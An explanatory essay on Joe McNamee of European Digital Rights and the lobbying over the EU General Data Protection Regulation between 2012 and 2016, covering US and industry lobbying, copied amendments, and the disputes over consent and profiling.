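# Joe McNamee on lobbying over the EU General Data Protection Regulation

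## Who is Joe McNamee, and what was being decided between 2012 and 2016?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put it forward in January 2012. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had implemented through its own law. Companies, trade associations, foreign governments and civil rights groups all tried to shape the new text during the negotiations. Joe McNamee did so for the civil rights side as head of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association of privacy and digital rights groups.

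### McNamee and his office

McNamee came to EDRi from industry. He told Rand, in *An Interview with Joe McNamee Executive Director of EDRi* (2018), that he started on the help desk of the internet provider CompuServe in Britain at the end of 1995, moved to Brussels about two years later, and then spent 11 or 12 years at a lobbying firm that worked for the European association of internet service providers. CircleID's author page, *Joe McNamee*, identifies the firm as Political Intelligence and mentions an earlier job with an Irish Green member of the European Parliament. The Council of Europe's *Speakers' biographies* note that, at the firm, he worked on the EU directives on e-commerce and on privacy in electronic communications.

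Digital rights groups from several countries founded EDRi in 2002, but it had no lasting presence in Brussels until McNamee opened its office there in 2009. Before that, its members worked together through "a handful of mailing lists" (EDRi, 2018). In 2018 McNamee announced that he would step down at the end of the year, and the American privacy group EPIC gave him an award a few weeks after he left (EPIC, *The 2019 International Privacy Champion Awardees*, 2019).

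McNamee was himself an experienced lobbyist. EDRi has been on the EU's public register of lobbyists since 28 January 2011, according to LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)*. McNamee told Rand that EDRi worked on the GDPR before the Commission had drafted it, met officials from the member states, the Commission and the Parliament, and published its own proposed amendments online. So he can't have objected to the industry campaign merely because outsiders were talking to lawmakers.

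EDRi had a tiny staff. Its *Annual Report 2012* lists McNamee and two advocacy managers, Kirsten Fiedler and Marie Humeau, and mentions an office manager who joined that year. They served 32 member groups on a reported income of about €233,000. Data protection was one of about six issues they worked on, and in 2012 a campaign against an international anti-counterfeiting treaty took up much of their energy. In its review of 2015, EDRi reported that it had six paid staff by the end of 2014, but still called itself "dramatically under-resourced".

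### How the text moved, and who could touch it

McNamee and two colleagues wrote *Activist guide to the Brussels maze*, a manual on EU lawmaking for campaigners. It is useful here because it shows when in the process an outsider can still change something. The first edition (McNamee, Fiedler and Humeau, 2012) came out in the year the GDPR was proposed.

Only the Commission can propose EU laws. It held two public consultations on data protection between 2009 and early 2011, along with meetings for companies and national authorities, according to its *Safeguarding Privacy in a Connected World* (2012). Once the responsible department has a draft, the other departments get three weeks to comment, and the proposal can't proceed until all of them support it. McNamee and colleagues called this a key moment because an outsider who can't persuade one department may find an ally in another.

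The GDPR draft leaked at this stage, in December 2011. When the Commission published the official proposal on 25 January 2012, the maximum fine had fallen from 5% to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. Fiedler noted this in EDRi (2012) and wrote that lobbying since the leak seemed to have weakened some of the provisions.

The proposal then went to the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Both had to agree on it. In the Parliament, the civil liberties committee (LIBE) led on the GDPR, and other committees, including the internal market and consumer committee (IMCO), gave opinions. The German Green Jan Philipp Albrecht was LIBE's rapporteur, the member who steers a bill.

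Committee amendments probably gave outsiders their best chance to change the bill. Any member of the Parliament may table them, even one who does not sit on the committee and has never followed the bill, so a lobbyist with a drafted amendment needs only one willing member. LIBE received more than 3,000 proposed amendments, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. EDRi lobbied at this stage too, sending written comments to LIBE and four other committees. EDRi's *The Data Protection Archive* lists all of these comments, along with its protests against the opinions that IMCO and the industry committee issued in early 2013.

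Because 3,000 amendments were too many to vote on sensibly, Albrecht and his counterparts in the other political groups negotiated compromise amendments. The vote, planned for April 2013, was postponed several times during the negotiations. On 21 October 2013, LIBE adopted the resulting changes to more than 80 articles in less than an hour. Six disputed compromises went to separate votes, and all passed. Such compromises are negotiated in private, and McNamee and colleagues warned campaigners that "by the time a compromise is reached, it is too late". The whole Parliament confirmed its position at first reading on 12 March 2014. At that stage, only a political group or a tenth of all members can still table changes.

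The Council took much longer. National officials negotiate there under instructions from their ministries, and drafts rarely become public. Outsiders can lobby a government's staff in Brussels or its ministry at home, but otherwise they depend on leaks. EDRi based a critical analysis on one such leak in March 2015. The Council agreed its negotiating position, known as a general approach, on 15 June 2015, fifteen months after the Parliament's vote. EDRi blamed "extensive delaying tactics" by certain governments.

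Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then met in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings to settle one text. It opened on 24 June 2015, according to *Europe's big opportunity* (2015), an opinion from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog. McNamee's manual, *Activist guide to the Brussels maze 2.0* (McNamee, Fiedler and Humeau, 2015), is at its most critical on trilogues. It counted 1,557 such meetings between 2009 and 2014 and complained that the Parliament, after thirty years of seeking equal power with the Council, had started to give that power away. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) gives a milder account, in which the institutions wanted flexibility and the Parliament soon enlarged its delegations beyond the rapporteur and the committee chair so that more of its political groups were represented.

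Access at this stage depends on personal contacts. EDRi said that in the trilogue on another 2015 law, on equal treatment of internet traffic, its staff obtained draft after draft and often had only a few hours to comment on a long legal text. A large company's lawyers can work at that pace more easily than EDRi's office of six.

The GDPR trilogue ended on 15 December 2015, 1,420 days after the Commission's proposal. The announcement by the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU, *'Data Protection' Package* (2015), called the deal informal because the 28 member states still had to confirm it. LIBE approved the text two days later. The Council adopted its formal position on 8 April 2016, the Parliament accepted it on 14 April, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 27 April. *EU decision making at a glance*, a chart from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,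 gives the signing date and the day the law began to apply, 25 May 2018. In practice, outsiders could no longer change the wording of the law after December 2015.

### The terms in dispute

The negotiators argued over a fairly small set of legal terms. A supermarket with a loyalty card can illustrate most of them.

Personal data are any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The list of what a cardholder bought last month is personal data, even if nothing in it is intimate. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, here the supermarket chain. A computing firm that only stores the records on the chain's instructions is not the controller.

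A controller may not use personal data just because it has them. It needs at least one of six legal grounds:

- Consent: the shopper ticks a box to receive recipes by e-mail.
- Contract: the shop uses her address to deliver the groceries she ordered.
- Legal obligation: the shop keeps invoices because tax law requires it.
- Vital interests: she collapses in the aisle, and staff give the ambulance crew the allergy details on her file.
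- Public task: the town hall keeps a register of residents.
- Legitimate interest: the shop checks online orders for signs of stolen bank cards.

Consent was one of the two points that caused the most dispute. It has to be a free and informed choice about a specific use, but people can signal agreement in many ways, and a shop would like to infer it from a customer's continued use of its card. The Commission wanted consent to be explicit, meaning "either on a statement or on a clear affirmative action". McNamee's side wanted to keep the word "explicit", and others wanted to remove it.

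A controller relying on legitimate interest does not need the person's agreement. It weighs its own interest against the person's rights and may go ahead if those rights do not outweigh it. The fraud check passes this test easily. It is much less obvious that the shop may follow the same customer around the web to choose advertisements for her, but the shop, as controller, makes the first judgement itself. A regulator or a court may disagree later, if the case reaches them.

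Under purpose limitation, a controller that collects data for one stated purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. For example, a shop that took an address for deliveries may not pass it to a life insurer together with a record of cigarette purchases.

Pseudonymous data replaces a person's name with a code. A supermarket's analysts, for example, see only that customer 48213 buys nappies every Tuesday. They can still single her out and send her a voucher, and someone at the company holds the list that connects codes to names. Throughout the negotiations, the parties debated how lightly the law should treat such data.

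Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict something about a person. For example, software might guess that a shopper has diabetes because she buys sugar-free products and foot cream. If the system then refuses her a store credit card without a human looking at the case, it has made an automated decision. Profiling can happen without such a decision, and McNamee argued, in part, that the law should limit it even then.

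### Three aims

EDRi described the reform as having three priorities: to modernise the rules, to harmonise them across the EU, and to maintain existing levels of protection. The European Commission did not list its aims this way in its main policy paper of January 2012, but it argued for the first two at length. It wrote that the 1995 Directive dated from when the internet was "in its infancy", and that a company active across Europe might have to deal with 27 different national laws. To replace these with a single law, the Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It expected this to save companies about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs.

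The third aim was a promise that protection would not fall below the level of the 1995 Directive. The Commission had called this an "absolute red line" at the outset, according to EDRi's *Citizens' groups from around the world call on EC to defend privacy* (2015). By then leaked Council drafts had made EDRi doubt the promise, and 66 organisations asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to repeat it. In July, the headline of EDRi's *EU Commission* (2015) reported that the Commission had "finally" confirmed it, which suggests that he was slow to answer. The promise mattered because harmonised rules can be weak or strict, so a country with strict law in 1995 could end up with less protection.

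EDRi and five other groups measured the final text against these aims in December 2015, in the joint statement that also carried McNamee's verdict.

### Whose words

McNamee's views survive in three kinds of text, and they do not carry equal weight as evidence of what he thought.

He signed or co-signed some of them, including the manual, which he wrote with two co-authors, and EDRi's *Data protection package concluded* (2015). The latter is easy to misattribute because its byline is "By EDRi" and only a note at the bottom credits the contribution to Joe McNamee.

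In others he is quoted or interviewed, and he is responsible only for the quoted words. The two long interviews, with Rand and with Baker, in *Joe McNamee moves on from EDRi*, date from the end of his time in the job, when he knew the outcome. They are good evidence of his settled opinion but weaker evidence of what he thought in, say, 2013.

The largest group consists of unsigned EDRi press releases, position papers and annual reports. McNamee ran the office that issued them and presumably agreed with most of what they said, but a colleague may have written any given line, and EDRi also had to speak for its member groups. EDRi's wording is sometimes close to his own. EDRi's *Data Protection Package* (2015), an unsigned statement from the day after the trilogue deal, quotes McNamee as saying that the agreement "appears to have saved" the essentials of data protection. The joint statement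 by the six groups, EDRi's *EU Data Protection Package*, repeats the quotation. EDRi's annual review uses nearly the same sentence without his name, but changes "appears to have saved" to "has saved".

Some EDRi articles that readers might take for McNamee's are signed by someone else. Fiedler, for example, wrote the February 2012 piece on lobbying after the leak.

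## How did McNamee say the lobbying worked, and does the evidence support him?

McNamee and his office described the lobbying piece by piece from December 2011 onwards. They said that US officials got the bill weakened before the Commission published it, and that companies then sent the Parliament the same message through several organisations. In their account, members tabled the companies' wording as their own amendments, and industry studies supplied alarming cost figures. The only part McNamee signed was an analysis of an American lobbying paper, but he repeated some of the account in interviews in 2013 and 2018. The rest comes from EDRi articles that are unsigned or by Fiedler.

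### The American notes and Article 42

In December 2011, while the Commission's departments were commenting on the draft, senior figures in the US Department of Commerce telephoned top Commission staff about it. EDRi's *US lobbying against draft Data Protection Regulation* (2011) reported the calls and published an "informal note" that the department had circulated. A second note followed on 16 January 2012, nine days before the official proposal.

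One of the targets was Article 42 of the leaked draft. Under this article, for example, an American company ordered by a New York court to hand over e-mails stored in Dublin could not have obeyed unless a treaty covered the request or a European authority had approved it first. The Department of Commerce objected that this could delay or block access to information held by US firms, as Fiedler reported in EDRi's *US continue pushing on EU Commission against Data Protection proposals* (2012). The Commission left the article out of its proposal.

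EFF, an American digital rights group, attributes the deletion to US pressure. The pressure is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish. EDRi wrote that several departments gave negative opinions on the draft "partly as a result" of the American campaign. But EDRi's own list of documents dates the first note to 21 December, the same day as the opinions of the trade and information society departments. The note can hardly have shaped those opinions, although the phone calls may have. The trade department might also have disliked Article 42 without any prompting.

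McNamee's signed contribution came a year later, in EDRi's *US lobbying against the data protection reform intensifies* (2013), which he wrote with Janneke Sloetjes of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and the lawyer Douwe Korff. It answered a third American paper, which had no letterhead or named author. Much of the reply is mockery, but some of it is specific. The Americans had complained that companies would get too little time to report a data breach to regulators and the people affected. McNamee and his co-authors pointed out that the bill treated these as separate duties. A company had to tell the regulator within 24 hours "where feasible", and could explain a delay, while it had to tell affected people "without undue delay".

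They had read the text correctly, but the complaint about the deadline had some merit. In *The Politics of Datafication*, a Helsinki dissertation on the lobbying, Hildén (2019) notes that EDRi's own proposed amendments mentioned "breach fatigue" and would have extended the deadline to 72 hours. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator.

### One message, several senders

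EDRi's *Lobby groups take CTRL+V of data protection proposal* (2013) called the next technique "three for the price of one". A large company lobbies in its own name, its trade association repeats the message, and an association of associations repeats it again. EDRi's example of the last was the Industry Coalition for Data Protection. In 2018 McNamee told Baker that he recalled new trade associations such as Tech America Europe "springing up from nowhere", an Alliance for Data Protection that brought the existing associations together, and a think tank whose views closely resembled those of the big technology companies. He called this American-style lobbying and said it had poisoned trust in Brussels.

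Documents from outside EDRi support McNamee's claim of repetition. Hildén compared submissions to the Commission's 2011 consultation and found a nearly identical paragraph in those from AmCham EU (the American Chamber of Commerce's Brussels arm) and DigitalEurope (an association of technology companies). The two groups also proposed identical wording on fines, according to Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief*. In the Netherlands, Bits of Freedom used freedom of information requests to obtain lobbyists' letters to the government, and found that many companies belonged to several coalitions at once, including some created to lobby on the regulation.

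McNamee did not name the think tank. It may have been the European Privacy Association, which Rossi (2018) mentions in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*. The association's founder, Karin Riis-Jørgensen, a former Danish member of the European Parliament, was also a senior adviser at Kreab, one of the consultancies that Rossi says companies hired.

EDRi's complaint is awkward because EDRi is itself an association whose members, such as Open Rights Group, also lobby under their own names. Sending the same message through several bodies is fairly normal in Brussels. The stronger objection is that lawmakers may mistake one group of companies for many independent voices, particularly when the bodies are new and their funding is unclear.

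Business was also less united than this account suggests. *Choosing lobbying sides* (2018), a statistical study of lobbying on the GDPR, found that a firm's main line of business best explained which side it took. Finance and retail firms faced particular costs and had reason to oppose the bill, but a large and varied group of other firms outmatched them. The lobbying message also changed over time. *Shifting battlegrounds* (2026), which used machine learning to sort the topics of every lobbying document from two GDPR consultations, found that firms first fought over what the law would include and later turned to the more specific interests of other groups.

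### Copied amendments

The best-known evidence came from Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist. While talking to members of the Parliament, he realised that several had copied whole paragraphs from lobby papers, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. He and other activists built LobbyPlag, a website that set amendments beside leaked lobby papers so anyone could compare the wording.

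EDRi's examples came from the opinion that IMCO adopted in early 2013, so a committee had accepted the text they concern. Amazon and eBay supplied wording that loosened the requirement for explicit consent and removed a safeguard for people dealing with a much stronger company. AmCham EU's wording narrowed the article on profiling. IMCO also deleted the requirement that a company's internal data protection officer be independent, as AmCham EU and the European Banking Federation wanted, and softened the fines using wording from AmCham EU and DigitalEurope.

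A member who copied a lobby group's text could still have views of his own. Open Rights Group found that Malcolm Harbour, the British Conservative who chaired IMCO, and a colleague tabled AmCham EU's definition of pseudonymous data word for word. They then added a clause about the "disproportionate amount of time, expense and effort" needed to connect data to a person, which made the definition still more favourable to companies.

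LobbyPlag found lobby content in 25.45% of Harbour's amendments. The shares for two other British Conservatives, Sajjad Karim and Giles Chichester, were 23.64% and 22.73%. These figures look more precise than they are, because they are based on small numbers of amendments. Harbour's share is 14 out of 55, according to a press report that Stalder forwarded to a mailing list. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) counted ten amendments with lobby content for Chichester, which implies that he tabled 44 in total.

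These figures are the shares of each member's amendments that contain text from a known lobby paper. They do not measure how many of a member's words were copied, how many of his amendments passed, or how much of the final law lobbyists wrote. Privacy International's phrase "over 25% of content" could be misread as the share of words copied. The true shares could be higher, because LobbyPlag could only check papers that had leaked.

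Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 19 members who had tabled amendments copied from industry text. Nine of them, including Harbour and Chichester, belonged to the European Internet Foundation, a forum where members of the Parliament meet technology companies. The forum may have influenced them, but members who already cared about internet business would have been more likely both to join it and to table such amendments.

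Civil society groups also supplied text. Hildén reports that the Green member Eva Lichtenberger and the Pirate Party members Amelia Andersdotter and Christian Engström copied extensively from EDRi and Bits of Freedom. The political scientist Heike Klüver told DW, in *Beholden to lobbies?*, that the practice was not limited to this law. LobbyPlag's representative accepted that members need outside advice but objected that the copied text often made the bill worse. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, called just counting copied amendments "a very simplistic way of looking at it".

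She has a point, and LobbyPlag partly addressed it by rating what amendments would do. Its raters, who were privacy activists, judged that of roughly 3,160 amendments in LIBE, 1,263 (about 40%) would weaken privacy, 943 (about 30%) would strengthen it and 953 were neutral. That is a clear tilt towards weaker privacy, but not an overwhelming one.

Very little of the copied text reached the Parliament's final position. Hildén ran plagiarism software over the Parliament's adopted amendments and the leaked lobby papers. EDRi's paper had the highest overlap, at 16%, and AmCham EU's had 12%. He warns against relying on the individual percentages, because many matches were phrases that both sides had taken from the Commission's proposal. He also compared AmCham EU's paper with the Parliament's text himself and found only one passage that looked close enough to call copying. The IMCO examples therefore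 support EDRi's claim about how some members worked, but are poor evidence of what the Parliament as a whole finally wanted.

### The cost studies

In May 2013 the European Small Business Association presented a study of the bill's costs at a breakfast in the Parliament. EDRi's *If we assume the earth is flat*, an unsigned article, counted more than 50 uses of "assume" or "assumption" in the study's 45 pages. The study assumed that an earlier one by Britain's Direct Marketing Association was reliable. That earlier study had put the bill's impact on direct marketing at 330.98% of British companies' annual spending on it.

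EDRi treated the number as obviously absurd. It would be absurd as a cost of compliance, since a company facing a bill three times its marketing budget would stop marketing. But EDRi also joked that the figure amounted to a saving of about £750 per British citizen on unnecessary purchases, which suggests that it represented lost sales. Lost sales can exceed 100% of marketing spending, because companies expect each pound of advertising to bring in more than a pound of sales.

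The main weakness was that the association had asked companies for their own estimates without analysing in detail which of their practices the bill would affect. These companies had an interest in a high number and may not have been able to estimate the cost accurately. EDRi cited a survey for the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, in which 87% of businesses could not estimate what the bill would cost them. This is a good reason to distrust the 330.98% figure, but it does not show that the true cost was low. The marketing firms may also have known more about their likely costs than the average business did.

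EDRi slightly overstated its case on data portability, a person's right to take their data to another service. The small-business study assumed that firms would need new systems for this. EDRi replied that the duty covered only data already in a commonly used format, so firms would either be exempt or already have what they needed. But a shop that keeps its customer records in an ordinary database may still have to pay someone to extract one customer's file and send it securely.

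### The case against the bill

Industry had arguments that did not depend on such studies. DigitalEurope said the bill would create "useless paper trails" and unnecessary costs. AmCham EU warned that Europe had to remain an attractive place to do business, which Rossi reads as a threat to invest elsewhere. But Hildén found that business groups also wanted reform, because the national versions of the 1995 Directive differed so much. McNamee had some sympathy with them on this point. In DW's interview *EU data protection reform* (8 October 2013), he called it "somewhat unreasonable" to leave companies unsure which country's regulator they answered to.

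The US government argued against the bill on grounds of trade, free speech and policing. Its ambassador to the EU, William Kennard, said in December 2012 that the bill would slow transatlantic trade. The Department of Commerce feared that the right to have data erased would remove lawful speech from the internet, and that constant requests for explicit consent would overburden people. American officials told a parliamentary hearing in October 2012 that the bill would damage the exchange of data between law enforcement agencies. According to McNamee and his co-authors, Paul Nemitz, a Commission official, replied that the provisions in question were already EU law and had not had the predicted effects.

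EDRi's unsigned article *PRISM explains the wider lobbying issues surrounding EU data protection reform* (2013) suggested a further motive. The United States had no general privacy law and would not give up its surveillance powers, so European customers had reason to prefer European cloud services. The US government could therefore protect its companies only by weakening Europe's rules. This is plausible, but EDRi inferred it from American interests and produced no document in which an official states this motive.

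### Was it the biggest campaign Brussels had seen?

The same article called the campaign "the biggest lobbying effort that Brussels has ever seen". McNamee was more careful when he spoke to Baker in 2018, calling it the biggest he had "ever encountered". He had worked in Brussels for about twenty years by then, so his impression is some evidence. Viviane Reding, the commissioner in charge of the bill, called the lobbying the most aggressive she had witnessed, and the Austrian Socialist MEP Josef Weidenholzer said he had never experienced anything like it. In *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* (Hastings, 2013), campaigners called it the most intense the Parliament had seen.

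But nearly all of these people wanted a strong law, and none of them compared lobbying spending, meetings or staff with those on an earlier bill. The claim that the lobbying set a record is still an impression, although many well-placed people shared it.

The imbalance between the two sides is easier to measure. Ruohonen (2019), in *David and Goliath*, examined the 616 companies and business associations and 166 non-governmental organisations in the EU's lobbying register that declared an interest in privacy or data protection. The typical business lobbyist was not much richer than the typical non-governmental one, but the business total was far larger. Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft together declared about €19.5 million a year, which was slightly less than all 166 non-governmental organisations combined, and more than them once IBM was added.

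EDRi was not among the ten best-funded non-governmental organisations, but it ranked first among NGOs for connections, with 15 links to other registered bodies. AmCham EU had 23 and the European Banking Federation 41. Ruohonen's data are a snapshot from 2019, three years after the GDPR passed, and the budgets cover all of an organisation's EU lobbying, not just its work on the GDPR. The budgets also measure how much lobbyists could spend, not what they achieved.

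### What the lobbying achieved

Hildén tried to answer that question by comparing the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions and the final law with what each interest group had asked for. Businesses had dominated the early consultations, yet the Commission's proposal was closer to what civil society wanted. Individual members of the Parliament were very open to business lobbying, but the text the Parliament adopted was not significantly weaker than the Commission's. It contained some concessions, including lighter rules for pseudonymous data. The Council moved furthest towards what businesses wanted, and its version usually prevailed where it and the Parliament had proposed different changes.

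This supports McNamee's general claim that business won substantial changes, but it shifts attention away from the copied amendments. AmCham EU's separate category of pseudonymous data got into the Parliament's text but not the final law. AmCham EU and others had also asked for a "risk-based approach", under which companies have fewer duties when they judge a use of data to be less risky. The Parliament largely left this out, but it entered the law through the Council. Hildén considers it the most visible effect of the lobbying.

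McNamee also discussed governments, saying in the October 2013 interview that Britain's position was the American one, "by coincidence or otherwise". The hedge was sensible, because a government may agree with a company without having taken its advice. In the Netherlands, Bits of Freedom had the lobbyists' letters and could see that the government's position resembled them, but even there its researcher wrote that it was difficult to prove that one had caused the other. The Council also added so many national exceptions that global technology companies, which had wanted one set of rules, were probably disappointed too.

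### Did Snowden change the outcome?

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Four months later McNamee told DW that it was "quite extraordinary how little impact" the revelations had had. He saw only "a little bit of movement" on exports of data to countries outside the EU, especially the United States. He said the debate was continuing exactly as before on whether companies could build vast databases, or collect data and profile people without consent.

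Thirteen days later LIBE voted for a text that brought back a version of Article 42, numbered 43a. It barred EU countries from recognising or enforcing a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data unless a legal assistance treaty or similar agreement applied. EDRi had campaigned for the clause since early 2012, and Albrecht had tabled it as an amendment with little support. By the time the Snowden documents appeared, the deadline for amendments had passed, and EFF notes that members could vote on the clause only because it had already been tabled. The clause survives as Article 48 of the GDPR, in a weaker form that requires no prior approval from a regulator and leaves other legal grounds for a transfer open.

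The clause is consistent with what McNamee said because it falls within his exception. Rossi's thesis is harder to reconcile with McNamee's account, because Rossi argues that Snowden's revelations reversed the Parliament's direction on the whole bill. He searched leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries from January 2012 to March 2014 and found that coverage of internet privacy roughly tripled afterwards. He argues that politicians follow business advice on subjects that voters ignore, but become more cautious once the public is watching. In late May 2013, Albrecht complained that the Parliament was only watering down existing law. In October, LIBE backed his compromises with only one vote against, and he called the speed of the agreement "a surprise for everybody".

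Rossi's argument from timing is persuasive, but his newspaper count is less so, because his search terms would also catch articles about spying that never mentioned the bill. There were other causes too. In a doctoral thesis on the reform, Janciute gives weight to the Parliament's institutional culture and interests as well as to Snowden. Still, Hildén agrees that the revelations gave privacy campaigners an opportunity, and he finds that the Parliament's text strengthened people's rights well beyond the rules on exports. McNamee's remark therefore looks too gloomy about the Parliament, where members were already negotiating the compromises that LIBE was about to adopt.

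McNamee's claim was much more accurate about the governments. Hildén found that the revelations had no significant effect on the Council as a whole. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, publicly supported the reform after the revelations, but LobbyPlag's activists judged from leaked Council papers that most of the changes Germany proposed in the Council would have weakened it.

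## What did he want the law to say about consent, profiling and automated decisions?

McNamee wanted companies to ask people before using their data. In a November 2015 article, he and his EDRi colleague Diego Naranjo also called for the law to control what companies infer about people and what they do with those inferences. The detailed demands on consent come from unsigned EDRi papers and a joint statement with other groups.

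### "Explicit" or "unambiguous"

The Commission's 2012 proposal defined consent as a "freely given specific, informed and explicit indication" of a person's wishes. In its full response, *Position on the Regulation on the protection of individuals*, EDRi asked lawmakers not to change that definition. It complained that, under the 1995 Directive, companies collected data without people noticing, explained themselves in legalistic notices that few people read, and then claimed consent because someone had not unticked a box.

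The Parliament kept the word "explicit", but the Council took it out. The Council of the European Union's draft of 11 June 2015, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), required only that consent to the use of ordinary data be "unambiguous". The Commission and seven governments recorded reservations about removing "explicit". Britain thought even "unambiguous" was unjustified.

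In *General Data Protection Regulation*, a list of "red lines" issued during the trilogue, EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon and Privacy International said that the same argument had taken place in the 1990s. In 1990 the Commission proposed that consent should be "expressly given". After several years of negotiation, the Council chose "unambiguous" instead and gave an assurance that this did not lower protection. The groups argued that "unambiguous" was itself ambiguous, because a company could infer consent from something unrelated, such as browsing a website.

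This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the 1995 Directive didn't require people to signal consent by a statement or a "clear affirmative action" and the Council's 2015 draft did. Under that draft, a company would have struggled to claim that someone had consented merely by browsing. The Commission's "explicit" consent was also less strict than the word suggests, since the preamble to its proposal accepted "conduct which clearly indicates" agreement.

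Unambiguous consent still differed from explicit consent. A shopper who writes her e-mail address in a box marked "optional, for special offers" has agreed unambiguously, but she has not expressly stated that she agrees. The final law accepts this for ordinary data but requires explicit consent for sensitive data, such as health records, and for automated decisions. Its preamble also rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. EDRi therefore got most of what it had wanted from an explicit consent rule, although the law does not apply that rule to all data.

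Neither word does much to solve the problem of notices that nobody reads. Someone who clicks "I agree" without reading has consented explicitly but is no better informed. EDRi seems to have seen this problem, because it called for behavioural research on how free and informed people's consent really was.

### The flashlight app

People may also agree because they have no real choice. The red lines gave the example of a flashlight app that requires access to the phone's contact list. The app doesn't need the contacts to turn on a light, but a user who refuses can't have the app. The groups wanted Article 7(4) to ban this practice, known as tying.

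The Commission's proposal had used that paragraph for a different safeguard, which made consent invalid where there was a "significant imbalance" between the person and the controller, such as between an employee and an employer. The European Banking Federation wanted to delete this because it might apply to banks. The Parliament replaced it with almost exactly the rule EDRi wanted, which stopped anyone from making a service conditional on consent to data use that the service did not need. The Council left the paragraph empty.

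The final Article 7(4) is a compromise. Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the service depended on consent to unnecessary data use. The flashlight developer would very probably lose under this test. But the article does not ban the practice outright, so a company with a better reason can still argue its case, as a newspaper might if it offered free articles only to readers who accept targeted advertising.

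### Legitimate interest as a way round consent

In its position paper, EDRi called legitimate interest a loophole because strict rules on consent achieve little if a company can rely on another legal ground instead. A company will favour its own interests, outsiders can't check whether it considered the customer's interests at all, and few customers had been able or willing to go to court over it. EDRi also expected more companies to use this ground because the others had stricter safeguards.

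In its *Data protection series* (2013), a set of one-page briefings for members of the Parliament, EDRi accepted legitimate interest for exceptional, clearly defined cases. In the position paper, EDRi asked lawmakers to exclude direct marketing, to let people opt out without citing their personal circumstances, and to explain which interests counted.

The Parliament added a condition that the use must match the person's "reasonable expectations", and it gave people the unconditional opt-out. But in the preamble, it presumed that much direct marketing would qualify.

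The Council's draft favoured companies much more. It let a company reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one whenever the company's interests outweighed the person's. This would have badly damaged purpose limitation. Eleven governments and the Commission recorded reservations, and the negotiators dropped the clause.

The final law kept legitimate interest, and under its preamble direct marketing may qualify. EDRi wanted an unconditional opt-out but got one only for direct marketing, which people can stop without giving a reason. For other uses, they must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds.

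### Building a profile and acting on it

In EDRi's *The EU's data protection reform* (2015), Naranjo and McNamee wrote that "big data" means merging data to generate new data, rather than just having more of it. To profile someone, a company combines facts such as her age, a website she visited and a product she bought, and predicts that she will pay a higher price, or is a bad insurance risk, or might vote a certain way. Each fact may be harmless, and she may have disclosed it willingly, but she doesn't know what the company has guessed from them.

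The red lines divided profiling into two steps. A company first links data to produce new information about a person, then acts on the result, perhaps by refusing her a loan. According to EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon and Privacy International, the drafts dealt only with the second step, and it would be impossible "to object to the mere constitution of a profile".

Naranjo and McNamee found two gaps in the Council's draft, which protected people only against a "decision" based "solely" on automated processing. This protection did not apply if a company profiled someone but took no formal decision, or if the profile was only part of the basis for a decision. In either case, they wrote, the person would have "no specific right to object".

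EDRi's position paper listed three problems with profiles: they can be wrong, people can't verify them because the algorithms are often trade secrets, and they tend to reinforce discrimination. These are mainly problems with how companies use profiles. A better reason to regulate the first step, even if nobody acts on the profile, is that a stored profile can be put to new uses later. EDRi's 2013 briefings made this point about the police, who had already gained access to airline passenger records and financial data.

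Some governments agreed with the two-step analysis. Germany made the same distinction in a footnote to the Council's June 2015 draft, in nearly the same words as the red lines published later that year. It also wanted a rule on the calculation itself, modelled on its credit-scoring law, which required a scientifically recognised statistical method. Italy remarked that the article covered decisions based on profiling, not profiling as a technique.

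But the red lines overstated the gap. Building a profile uses personal data, so a company already needed one of the six legal grounds for it, as EDRi's own position paper acknowledged. The Council's draft also gave people a general right to object to uses based on legitimate interest, although they had to give grounds relating to their own situation. Naranjo and McNamee wrote more carefully that there was no *specific* right. The groups also overlooked the Parliament's version, which contained a right to object to profiling itself.

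Since the general rules had to govern the first step, it mattered whether those rules were strong. Naranjo and McNamee thought the negotiators had weakened them too:

- The Commission had wanted companies to limit data to the "minimum necessary". The Council required only that data be "not excessive".
- Companies could cite trade secrets when people asked to see or correct their data.
- Vague wording on "compatible" purposes undermined purpose limitation.
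- Legitimate interest let companies avoid asking for consent.

The phrase "not excessive" in the first complaint came from the 1995 Directive, so the Council was refusing an improvement rather than lowering the existing standard. The final law requires companies to limit data to what is "necessary", which is close to the Commission's proposal.

The two men also objected that the Council had let national governments restrict the rules on profiling for reasons such as national security or "other important objectives of general public interests". The Commission had proposed a similar power and the Parliament had removed profiling from it, but the Council put it back. They thought this would let governments get round the law. Governments would still have had to pass legislation that was "necessary and proportionate", but the list of permitted reasons was very broad.

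### Four versions of the article

In 2018 McNamee recalled the profiling article as Article 21, but it was Article 20 in the proposal and Article 22 in the final law. The mistake is understandable, because Article 21 of the proposal contained the national exceptions just described.

The European Parliament (2013) printed the Commission's wording beside LIBE's amendments, which the full Parliament confirmed in March 2014. The final wording is in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. The main differences are these:

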